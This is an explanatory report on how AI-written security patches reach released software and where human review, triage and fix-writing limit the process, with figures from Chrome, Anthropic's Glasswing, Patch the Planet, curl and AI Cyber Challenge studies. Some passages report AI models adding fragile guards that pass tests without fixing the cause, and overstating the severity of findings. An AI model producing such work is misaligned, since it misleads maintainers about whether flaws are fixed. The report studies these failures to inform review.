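# Human Review as the Limit on AI-Written Security Patches

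## How does an AI-written security fix reach released software?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for instance to read private files or take over a computer. A security patch is a code change meant to remove such a flaw. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these patches. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now search big programs for flaws and draft patches. In most projects, these patches must still be accepted by maintainers, the people who can approve changes to the software and release it.

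Much of this software is open source, so anyone may read the code and build it into other products. Programmers call the original project "upstream" of those products, and a fix sent upstream can eventually reach all of them. An outsider usually submits a fix as a pull request (PR), a proposed change that the project's reviewers examine. Accepting a pull request is called merging it.

Chrome is a convenient example of the whole route because Google has described its process in some detail and uses it for a great many fixes. *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* (Arntz, 2026) reports that one version in November 2026 fixed 204 security issues.

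### One flaw, from discovery to triage

On 14 August 2026 Google recorded a critical "use after free" flaw in WebGL, the part of the browser that lets web pages draw three-dimensional graphics. Google's September release note, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), lists the flaw as CVE-2026-84352. The identifier comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw one number so that vendors and system administrators can be sure they mean the same bug.

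A use after free is a memory-safety flaw, an error in which a program accesses memory it should not. Programs in C and C++ reserve memory when they need it and free it when they have finished. A use after free occurs when one part of a program frees a block of memory and another part later uses the old address to read or write there. By then the block may contain other data. If an attacker controls that data, they can often influence what the program does.

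The release note lists the component, the type of error, the severity and the date. Google may restrict the other details until most users have the fix, so this example uses an invented flaw of the same kind to show how the error works. Suppose a web page creates an image, asks the browser to draw with it, and deletes it before the drawing has finished. The drawing code still holds the address of the deleted image, and the browser crashes or does something worse.

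Fuzzing finds flaws by running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes and other faults. Chrome's security team now also has language models read the source code, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Early that year, the team's Gemini-based system found a flaw more than 13 years old that could have let a compromised web-page process trick the browser into reading local files. The team still uses fuzzers, which remain especially good at finding bugs that require a combination of seemingly unrelated operations.

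Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw normally tells the maintainers privately, and both sides withhold the details until a fix is out or a deadline passes. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) mentions several private channels that the security firm Trail of Bits encountered during a week of helping 19 open-source projects: a bug-reporting platform, GitHub's security advisories, mailing lists and private copies of the code. The deadline matters because a vendor can ship a fix that does not work. HotHardware's *Google Project Zero Discloses Privilege Escalation Flaw In Windows After Incomplete Patch* describes one such case. Microsoft released a patch in June, but Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, concluded that it had not fully fixed the flaw, told Microsoft so in September, and set a new 90-day deadline.

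The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious, and who should handle it. Chrome's staff used to spend five to 30 minutes or more on each report. An automated system now discards spam and duplicates, then tries to reproduce the bug from its proof of concept, an input or program that demonstrates the vulnerability. For the deleted image, the proof of concept would be a short web page that creates, draws and deletes the image in the wrong order. The system adds the date the bug entered the code and a severity rating, which developers can overrule, and sends the report to the person responsible for that component.

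A maintainer who can reproduce a crash must still decide whether it is a vulnerability. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports Kubernetes and other open-source infrastructure software, warns that some AI-written proofs of concept copy code out of a project and then attack the copy. This does not show whether anyone could attack the real program. Triage also depends on the project's threat model, its account of which attackers it defends against and what they can already do. For example, CNCF points out that if a program requires full administrative access to run, using it to take administrative actions is not a vulnerability. Evaluating a single report can take a maintainer hours or days, far longer than Chrome's figure, though the two probably cover different amounts of investigation.

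### Writing the fix and getting it accepted

Once Chrome's system has gathered the context of a bug, a "fixing agent", which is a language model that can use tools and work through many steps, produces several candidate patches. For the deleted image, one candidate might check that the image still exists before drawing it. Another might keep the image in memory until the drawing finishes, and a third might cancel the drawing. All three could stop the crash, but the check protects only the place where the agent put it, keeping the image uses more memory, and cancelling the drawing may change what the user sees.

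A critic agent evaluates which candidate patch fits best and prepares material to help developers judge it. The fixing agent and the critic then revise the patch in a loop that Google models on ordinary code review, until it works and follows the project's style. Next, test-writing agents add tests and make sure they run on all the platforms and configurations Chrome supports. Google says this step can save up to weeks of developer time. A developer reviews the result only after these steps are complete.

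By July 2026, language models were generating candidate fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities. Google gives no accompanying figure for how many of these candidates developers accept as written, rewrite or throw away.

After a developer picks up the patch, other people must also review it. Chrome's code comes from Chromium, an open-source project with its own rules. Chromium's *Code Reviews* requires a review of every change and approval from an "owner" of each directory the change touches. Owners are people with a record of substantial work on that part of the code. The change also needs approval from one other committer, a developer trusted with approval rights, if its author is a committer, or from two committers if its author is not.

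Chromium's AI coding policy fits AI-written code into this scheme by treating the person who sends it as the author. That person must understand the change, check its correctness and security properties, and be able to answer questions about it. If a human reviewer comments on a change that an agent created, the agent's human operator has to reply. At least two people, the sender and a second committer, must therefore understand an AI-written fix from a committer. The rule depends on the sender reading the change carefully, and Chromium's developers had doubts about that before the 2026 surge. In *AI coding policy*, a message to fellow Chromium developers, Byers (2025) wrote that code owners were starting to find review harder because more changes were arriving and some were of lower quality. He called the evidence anecdotal.

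Chromium lets a bot replace the human reviewer on changes that are verifiably safe, such as translation files or the exact reversal of an earlier change. Even then, the bot cannot give an owner's approval. The project set this limit so that one person could not quietly reverse a security patch alone. A new fix for a memory error does not qualify as verifiably safe.

Automated systems check the change as well as human reviewers. Chrome does this through continuous integration (CI), the practice of automatically building and testing a program as developers change it. Its CI runs the usual tests and has language models scan proposed changes for new vulnerabilities. In May 2026, this scanning blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production.

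### From merge to the user's machine

Merging puts the fix into Chromium's main code, which anyone can read. An attacker can then work backwards from the fix to the flaw while users still run the old version. The time between a fix becoming public and users having it installed is called the patch gap. To shorten it, Chrome's engineers copy urgent fixes from the main code straight into the version most people use, and watch that version for new crashes and regressions (things that worked before a change but not after it). Hale (2026) reported in *Google Chrome will now ship security updates every two weeks* that Chrome moved to updates every two weeks in September 2026. Google had already planned weekly security updates in between and was piloting two a week.

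Google says that triage, fixing, testing and release together take one to two days, but the dates of individual flaws suggest that many take longer. At least 18 days passed between the report of the WebGL flaw and the September release that fixed it. *Stable Channel Update for ChromeOS / ChromeOS Flex* (Menezes, 2026) lists another use-after-free flaw with the date 27 October. The update came out 22 days later, on 18 November, though users of Chrome on other systems may have had the fix sooner. Google's figure may count only working time and exclude the wait for the next release.

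The user then has to install the fix. Chrome downloads updates in the background but applies them only when the browser restarts, and people put off restarting. Google is working on a way to replace parts of the running browser so that most updates would not need a full restart.

A fix to a shared library takes longer to reach users. Chrome uses more than 2,300 outside components and ships about 1,700 of them to users in some form. If the deleted-image flaw were in one of those, the component's maintainers would have to accept the fix first. Chrome and every other product that contains the component would then adopt the new version, each on its own schedule.

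### When the patch comes from outside the project

CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, writes security fixes for open-source projects as well as for Google's own code. Popa and Flynn (2025) reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes in its first six months, or about 12 a month. Some of those projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code.

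CodeMender starts from a flaw and looks for its cause with a debugger and a code browser. It can also use fuzzing, static analysis (examining code without running it), differential testing (comparing how two versions behave) and solvers that reason about logical constraints. After writing a patch, it uses a language model to compare the old code with the new for regressions, and revises the patch if that check fails. As of October 2025, Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. The project's maintainers then reviewed it again and could reject it.

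The 72 patches all passed two rounds of human judgement. Popa and Flynn do not report how many patches the researchers held back or how many the maintainers declined, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

Google widened CodeMender's use in July 2026 but published no newer total of its patches. Popa and Flynn (2026) wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that CodeMender was already finding and fixing flaws inside Google, including in Chrome and Android. A week later, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that CodeMender would attach patches to reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. The service covers memory-safety flaws in C and C++ code, so it could handle a flaw like the one involving the deleted image. It passes the crash details and the surrounding code to CodeMender, then tests the patch in an isolated environment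 to check that it compiles, stops the crash and breaks none of the functionality tests. Google sends no patches to projects that restrict AI code, and any project can opt out.

Google engineers also review these patches, but Kilian and Ingram call this a temporary measure for the beta phase. If Google drops this review, the maintainer becomes the first human to examine the patch. In the version of CodeMender that Google offers to businesses, the customer's developers are responsible for reviewing and approving each patch before it enters their code, according to Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* that this version was still in preview in early November, when Google added human checks on the agent's local file changes and commands.

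### What the reviewer has to find out

A patch that passes every automated check applied to it is a *plausible* patch. A *correct* patch removes the cause of the vulnerability and leaves intended behaviour unchanged. Whoever approves an AI-written fix usually receives a plausible one and has to decide whether it is also correct, and whether the project should want it. That comes down to five questions:

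1. Does the patch remove the cause of the flaw?
2. Does it cover variants, meaning other routes to the same flaw and similar flaws elsewhere?
3. Does everything that should still work still work?
4. Does it hold against the attackers in the project's threat model?
5. Can the maintainers understand and look after the new code?

A patch has failed if the proof of concept still crashes the program, but a patch that stops the crash may have closed only one route to the underlying error. Stone (2022), then writing for Project Zero, therefore recommended root cause analysis, in which someone works out what the vulnerability is to be sure that a fix does more than break the demonstration. In one of CodeMender's cases, the crash report pointed to a heap buffer overflow, in which a program reads or writes beyond the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested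 elements while reading an XML file. A length check at the site of the overflow might well have stopped the crash without fixing that mistake.

Variants are harder, because a test covers only those somebody has thought of. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) calls a patch "correct" if it ends all exploitation of the reported vulnerability, "comprehensive" if it applies the fix everywhere it is needed, and "complete" only if it does both. Even before AI wrote any noticeable share of patches, vendors often released incomplete ones. In the first half of 2022, researchers detected and disclosed 18 zero-days, flaws that attackers were using before a patch existed. More comprehensive patching and regression tests could have prevented nine of them, according to Stone's count in iTnews' *Poor patching creates easy zero-day vulnerability reuse*,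 and four were variants of bugs from the year before. In the deleted-image case, a reviewer would want to know what else in the graphics code keeps the address of an image. People who have worked on that code may know at once. A machine can search for the same pattern, but somebody must first describe it correctly.

Tests are best at checking that a patch preserves existing behaviour. A good test suite catches many regressions with little effort, and a new test made from the proof of concept guards against the flaw coming back. But a suite covers only the behaviour that someone wrote a test for. If the agent's patch cancels the drawing when a page deletes its image, every test might pass and some existing websites might still go blank. Whether those websites were entitled to rely on the old result depends on what the software is for.

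The threat model is easy to overlook at this stage because triage has already used it, but it still matters because a patch can put the right check in the wrong place. Browsers run web pages in separate processes and assume that an attacker may take one over. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* describes a Firefox flaw in which a compromised page process could tamper with the browser's count of what was still using a piece of data, causing a use after free. A check inside the page process could pass a test run with an uncompromised process, but it would not stop an attacker who controls that process.

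Maintainability has the least to do with tests. Automated tools can enforce formatting and naming, but they are poor at detecting whether a patch duplicates a mechanism the project already has. Chrome, for example, has MiraclePtr, a family of pointer types built to neutralise use-after-free bugs. A code owner might refuse a patch that adds a hand-written check next to one of these pointers, even if the check is harmless.

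*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes a 2026 test in which two leading models tried to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code paths. They also added fragile guards that passed the tests without fixing the cause, and sometimes subtly changed how the application behaved. Because all six cases were hard, the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes to look for than to how common those mistakes are in everyday patching.

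Documentation can give a model some of the project knowledge needed to judge a patch, though anything no one has written down must still come from people who know the code. Chrome's developers write files that explain to language models which parts of the code may trust which others. Trail of Bits saw false alarms fall sharply when its models could consult the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects. That result concerns finding flaws rather than judging patches, but the same documents are relevant to both.

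### Three jobs for people

Confirming a flaw, designing a fix and reviewing the fix are separate tasks, and AI can speed up one without speeding up the others. A maintainer may spend a day on triage and still have no patch. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how prompting a model to produce a plausible report of a flaw takes little effort, while finding out that the report is wrong takes a lot of time and work.

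People who already know the code can design a fix quickly. Trail of Bits privately reported a cluster of issues to the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours, partly because they did not first have to make sense of a stranger's patch. Mozilla also had people design fixes, on a much larger scale, and over 100 of them contributed code for the patches that followed its AI bug hunt in Firefox.

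When OSS-Fuzz is used with CodeMender, the fuzzer supplies a crash that anyone can reproduce, so much of the triage is done before a person sees the report. The agent designs the patch, and the maintainer mostly reviews it. This saves effort only if reviewing the patch takes less work than writing one, which may not be the case. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a patch removes the cause of the crash has to trace that cause independently, which repeats much of the design work. CNCF advises people who report flaws to include an example fix, but warns them that maintainers, who know the code better, may direct a model to write their own.

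Published accounts of the process tend not to separate writing a fix from reviewing it. Google lists five steps for Chrome: finding the bug, triaging it, fixing it, releasing the update, and applying it in the user's browser. CNCF lists four stages and puts "developing and releasing fixes" in a single one. Neither lists review separately, so when a project reports bugs waiting at the "fix" stage, they may still need a patch or may already have one awaiting review.

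## Where do the fixes pile up?

Two large AI bug hunts have public running counts of what happens to their findings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, runs one, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs the other with Trail of Bits. In both, most findings have stopped before any maintainer has a patch to review.

### Anthropic's disclosure figures

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept the model from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself with Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and tracks the results on a public disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the dashboard does not include flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find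 and quietly fix in their own software.

Each finding begins as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before triage. Anthropic may pass it to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces and triages it, then writes a report for the maintainers. Or Anthropic may send the finding directly to the maintainers without that check, as some have requested. The maintainers can then acknowledge the report and eventually release a fix.

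The dashboard's latest update is dated 2 November 2026. Its first figures are from 22 May, and Coopersmith (2026) shared them with a security mailing list the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,752 (high and critical only) | 6,376 (16.8% of candidates) |
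| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (6.9% of candidates) | 5,087 (13.4% of candidates) |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | 3,635 (71.5% of reports) |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4% of reports) |

The May review figure comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the project's first weeks. The figure covers only candidates that the model rated high or critical, and includes a few that Anthropic assessed without an outside firm.

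From May to November, the share of candidates that had reached a maintainer rose from 69 to 134 per 1,000, and the share with a released fix rose from four to 17 per 1,000. Reports without a known patch still increased from 1,499 to 4,458, because total reports grew by 3,491 and total patches by only 532.

The main bottleneck in this programme is confirming flaws and writing them up. The largest backlog is at the first stage, where nearly 31,600 candidates had not gone through outside review by November, although Anthropic had sent some of those to maintainers anyway. The company calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step". The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as valid, but only 1,862 of these had gone on to maintainers by that route. Some of the remaining 4,147 will be bugs that somebody had already reported, which the firms still count as valid, but Anthropic says it is also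 holding many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them.

The steps after a bug is reported are harder to see. Anthropic counts a patch only once the maintainers have released it, so its figures also combine writing a fix with reviewing it. One clue in the May update is that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to *design* patches. The update also gives an average of two weeks to patch a high or critical bug, but maintainers had patched only 75 of about 530 such bugs by then, so the average almost certainly leaves out the slow ones.

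### More issues wait for a patch than for a reviewer

OpenAI and Trail of Bits do count the writing and the accepting of patches separately. Their joint programme, Patch the Planet, gives an open-source project a week of a security engineer's time, with AI models to help find flaws and prepare fixes. In early November Trail of Bits listed 2,055 issues across 72 codebases:

- 1,376 issues (67%) were confirmed and reported but had no patch.
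- 679 issues (33%) had a patch. Maintainers had merged 472 of these patches, and 207 were still open.

For every patch waiting on a maintainer's decision, between six and seven issues were waiting for someone to write a patch. Maintainers had already accepted 70% of the patches they had received.

Patch the Planet has few open pull requests and many issues without a patch. This counts against the general claim that patch review is the bottleneck. If review were holding everything else up, one would expect many open pull requests and few issues without a patch. Triage cannot explain the 1,376 issues either, because they have already been confirmed.

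The figures do not show that reviewers have capacity to spare, though, because reviewers can only fall behind on patches that have been written. If agents drafted fixes for all 1,376 issues overnight, the number of open patches would jump from 207 to 1,583, and review might become the bottleneck. The engineers may also hold back patches when they know a project is busy, in which case some of the issues "awaiting a patch" are really waiting for a reviewer. One participating maintainer praised the findings and added that the project would take a while to get through them all.

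These patches are probably also easier to review than most. The engineer has spent a week in the code and can talk to the maintainers, one of whom said the patches needed only minor tweaks. The 679 patches are all either merged or still open, so the count includes none that a maintainer rejected. If rejected patches are dropped from the count or their issues are counted as unpatched again, the true acceptance rate is below 70%.

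### What a one-day count leaves out

Both sets of figures are snapshots, so they compare fixes for older reports with a total that includes recent ones. A project might receive 100 reports at the start of every month and fix each one exactly two months later. Just before the end of the third month, it would have received 300 reports and fixed 100. It would seem to be fixing only a third of its bugs, although it would eventually fix them all. If the third batch had contained 400 reports, the share would have been 17%, even with everyone working at the same speed.

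Anthropic's reports sped up in much the same way. The company keeps a ledger with an entry for every finding it has reported or plans to report. Until the disclosure window closes, an entry does not name the project or the bug, but it includes a hash, a digital fingerprint that anyone can later check the full report against. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has gone through the ledger several times. As of the late-August update, 2,298 entries were marked as reported or fixed, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By 2 November there were 5,083, based on the breakdown in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). More than half of them had entered the ledger in the previous ten weeks, which is shorter than the usual 90-day disclosure period.

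The share of bugs patched also depends on their severity. In May, maintainers had patched about 14% of the high and critical bugs that Anthropic had reported. Subtracting those from the totals leaves 22 patches for nearly 1,100 less serious reports, or about 2%. Maintainers evidently deal with the dangerous bugs first. When a programme starts reporting more minor bugs, its patched share will fall even if maintainers are patching the serious ones faster than before.

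Some reports may never lead to a fix because the flaw isn't real. By November Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, and it warns that these may include false positives. It had opened this channel to more projects in October with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a project the model's findings as soon as a scan is done. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says it did so because people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and the company was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate". The service removes this bottleneck for Anthropic by leaving the triage to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

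Between the updates of 2 October and 2 November, Anthropic discovered that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. It stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn, and three of the dashboard's totals fell, including the total of reports and the number that maintainers had acknowledged. This probably explains why the November figure for direct reports is only 3,225, when Anthropic said in early October, according to Poireault, that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports. Somebody still had to read the duplicates before they were removed from the count. If Anthropic had sent all 1,654 ledger entries that it has since marked as duplicates, the patched share of everything maintainers received would be 9.3%, not 12.4%.

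Anthropic said in May, however, that it was probably undercounting patches, because projects sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic then has to look for the patch, and it uses Claude to do so.

### VulnCheck's objections

Garrity's harshest verdict is in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen notes that the post ends with an advertisement for its products, which may explain the tone. Most of the numbers are Anthropic's own, and Cornelißen found that they matched the dashboard, but Garrity's interpretation of them is more debatable.

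His main figure is the ledger's count of fixed findings, which has risen by only 15 since September, to 217, while the total of candidates rose by nearly 12,000. The dashboard, however, shows 629 patched findings, 208 more than at the previous reading, over the same period. Garrity had himself pointed out the gap in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, and asked whether anyone was reviewing the ledger properly. A likely cause is delay. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details, and the ledger may list a bug as fixed only after that. But Anthropic has not said so explicitly, and it had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared.

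VulnCheck also keeps its own list of vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, assembled from CVE records, GitHub advisories and changes to the Linux kernel. By 9 November the list had 442 entries, twice the number of findings marked as fixed in the ledger.

Garrity is also suspicious of the true-positive rate, the share of reviewed findings that prove to be real. It rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November even as duplicates and withdrawals multiplied. Both could happen because of how Anthropic defines the rate. The outside firms decide whether a finding is real before the maintainers have given their view, and a real bug counts as a true positive even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers will never fix it because it falls outside their threat model. The rate also covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms have reviewed, so it can't be extended to the rest. Anthropic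 calls the number of true positives "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slow to arrive.

A smaller test shows how much the true-positive rate depends on its definition. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional penetration testers assessed 97 high and critical findings from an early version of OSS Scanner. One was invalid, and 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, leaving 85 that met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. The true-positive rate would be 99% by the dashboard's definition, but 88% of the findings gave maintainers something new and worth acting on.

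The objection on severity is stronger. Of the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The outside firms had seen the same tendency by May, when they and Anthropic upheld a high or critical rating for 62% of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated that way. Anthropic now concedes that its reports can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong, and visitors to the dashboard can filter it by who made the assessment. Garrity had also asked for the component scores behind each rating, which would show where Claude's judgement goes wrong, but the ledger did not include them as of September. Inflated ratings directly harm maintainers, because a minor bug marked "critical" goes to the front of the queue.

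Anthropic marks a ledger entry "duplicate" when it repeats another of Anthropic's own findings, and puts bugs already known to others under "withdrawn". Duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, according to the table in Garrity's post (the text has 1,654). Garrity mistakenly took this as proof of his earlier warning that the longer Anthropic held on to its findings, the more often other people would find and fix the bugs first. Withdrawn entries, which do include bugs known to others, rose from 245 to 419. The warning itself was reasonable, since in September Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The dashboard's current definition leaves such cases out of the patched total.

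In June, Garrity (2026) complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and the only one with a CVE number in the original Glasswing announcement. He also complained that the ledger gave CVE numbers for only 14 findings, although all the published ones had them. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. The November dashboard includes the FreeBSD flaw and a much longer list of identifiers.

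### Five findings, one vulnerability

In May, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool and library with more than 20 billion installations, received a report by Mythos Preview listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in their code. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team spent several hours on the five. Three were false positives describing behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity.

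This was a hard test for the model, because people and machines had already examined curl's code more thoroughly than almost any other. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. The Mythos report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found barely any false positives among those, so the model's mistakes were mostly in which findings it called vulnerabilities.

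The same thing happened on a larger scale in November. After curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, one rated medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the result: the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the very vulnerability it described. (VulnCheck had quoted an interim count of six confirmed and 19 rejected out of 34.)

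Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, and 11% identified a vulnerability. This difference largely explains how Anthropic can publish a very high true-positive rate while a maintainer is unimpressed. Curl has also raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the 11% figure. People on other projects have been happier with the reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted by Pogorelec, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, and that a working exploit lets an engineer verify a flaw right away.

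Curl's account also helps distinguish the three human jobs of triage, writing fixes and review. Many of the 45 reports came with a suggested patch. A few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems and had not yet looked at another 23 ordinary bugs in the same delivery. Stenberg says triage and writing fixes kept them busy. He also asks outsiders to help review proposed changes, so review takes effort too, but he does not describe a backlog of finished patches waiting for approval.

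### Projects that can put people on it

The situation is very different where the organisation that finds the bugs also employs the people who fix them. Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. The flood of reports was no smaller there, and by March 2026 the team had received more than in the whole of 2025. Google responded by automating the early stages, and estimates that automated triage alone saves developers hundreds of hours a month. Language models also drafted most of the candidate fixes, so developers could concentrate on judging them. The 1,072 fixes are the best available evidence that people can review many more patches if machines do enough of the earlier work. However, Google does not publish how many bugs or patches are still waiting, so there is no way to tell how close its reviewers are to their limit.

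Firefox security fixes jumped similarly, with more of the work done by hand. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. It attributes 271 of the 423 to Mythos Preview's search of Firefox 150, and rated 180 of those as high severity. Outside researchers reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other models, and older techniques such as fuzzing.

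The average open-source project in Anthropic's programme had received seven or eight reports by November and released about one fix. Firefox had 423 fixes in a month, so the difference lies in who is available to do the work, not in the number of bugs per project. Anthropic made a similar comparison in May, when business customers using its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It said they were faster largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and have to go through coordinated disclosure.

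More than 100 people contributed code to this effort, about one for every four of April's fixes. Mozilla says people wrote and reviewed the patches while others handled triage, tested the fixes, managed the releases and built the bug-finding system, and it mentions long days over several months. It does not say how many patches began as a model's draft, how many of the code contributors also reviewed other people's patches, or how long finished patches waited for approval. The Firefox case therefore shows that a large team can complete hundreds of fixes in a month, but not whether the team spent more time writing or reviewing them.

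## How often is an AI-written patch wrong after passing its tests?

The best evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in open-source programs without human help. The programs contained 63 known vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on old bugs, so that no language model could reproduce the fix from its training data.

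Team Atlanta, which won the final, gave the same 63 vulnerabilities to ordinary coding agents in early 2026. The team's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten configurations, each pairing one of five language models with one of four agent frameworks, the software that lets a model search a codebase, edit files and run commands. The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Every agent ran with its default settings.

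Each agent received the program's code, an input that crashed it and the crash log, and had up to three attempts at a patch. After each attempt a script applied the patch, compiled the program, ran the project's own tests and replayed the crashing input. If any step failed, the agent saw the error and could try again. Members of the team then read all 630 patches and cross-checked 456 of them, looking for patches that had passed every automated check but either did not properly fix the flaw or broke something else.

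The best configurations patched about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities correctly, and about 20% of their plausible patches were wrong. The weakest patched about 36 correctly, and about 40% of its plausible patches were wrong.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) provide a baseline from the year before in *SoK*, a study of the whole competition. They ran two agents on the same vulnerabilities using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was available to the contestants. The agents were an early version of Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta's contest entry.

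| Agent | Correct patches (of 63) | Plausible patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval, 2025 | 31 | 26 of 57 (46%) |
| Claude Code, 2025 | 33 | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| Weakest configuration, 2026 | about 36 | about 40% |
| Best configurations, 2026 | about 45 | about 20% |

Most of the improvement doesn't show up in the test results. Claude Code's patches passed the automated checks for 53 vulnerabilities in 2025, and the rounded figures for 2026 imply about 56 for the best configuration. The number of wrong patches among those that passed fell from 20 to about 11. The same 2026 figures imply that the weakest configuration passed the checks for about 60 vulnerabilities, slightly more than the best one, so a project that compared the two by test results alone would probably have picked the worse one.

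These numbers are rough. Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once and describes the exercise as a look at the trend, not a fully rigorous experiment. The 2025 figures pool three runs, which if anything makes the older agents look better than they were.

The 2025 comparison also reports how long checking took, which is rare. Claude Code's patches cost $119.53 in model fees, and one person took a week to confirm which of them were right.

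The accuracy of the contest systems is harder to judge. Of the submitted patches, 83.8% of Team Atlanta's and 79.2% of Trail of Bits' were correct, but two other finalists scored only 31.7% and 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute those low scores mainly to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Another team, Shellphish, scored 100%, probably because it filtered its patches strictly and because of which vulnerabilities it happened to patch. These percentages mostly reflect how cautious each team was, since a system that can hold back doubtful patches will look more accurate than one that has to answer every time. The systems also found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities and patched 12 of them.

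### What the wrong patches got wrong

Team Atlanta's reviewers found 145 wrong patches among those that passed the checks, or 14 to 15 for an average configuration. They sorted them by type of error, with a few patches counted under more than one:

- **Behaviour changed or broken (55).** Several agents correctly added a check for a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, but also made the function return early. It then skipped work that it should still have done.
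- **Symptom treated, cause left alone (38).** In one program a pointer still held the address of memory that was no longer valid. Agents reset the pointer where the program crashed. The shared function that should have set it correctly in the first place stayed as it was.
- **Guard too weak (28).** To stop a program from reserving enormous amounts of memory, some agents compared the requested size with the data remaining in the buffer. Their limit was so loose that huge requests still got through.
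- **Wrong function or type (15).** Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, had a flaw because it trusted the length that a packet reports for itself. An attacker can write any number there. Many agents kept using the same number in their patches.
- **Wrong kind of defence (15).** A flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, involved lookups through JNDI, a Java service that fetches objects by name. Many agents restricted the lookups to a list of approved protocols, when the right fix was to turn them off.
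- **Disputed (4).** The reviewers could not agree whether the patch was wrong.

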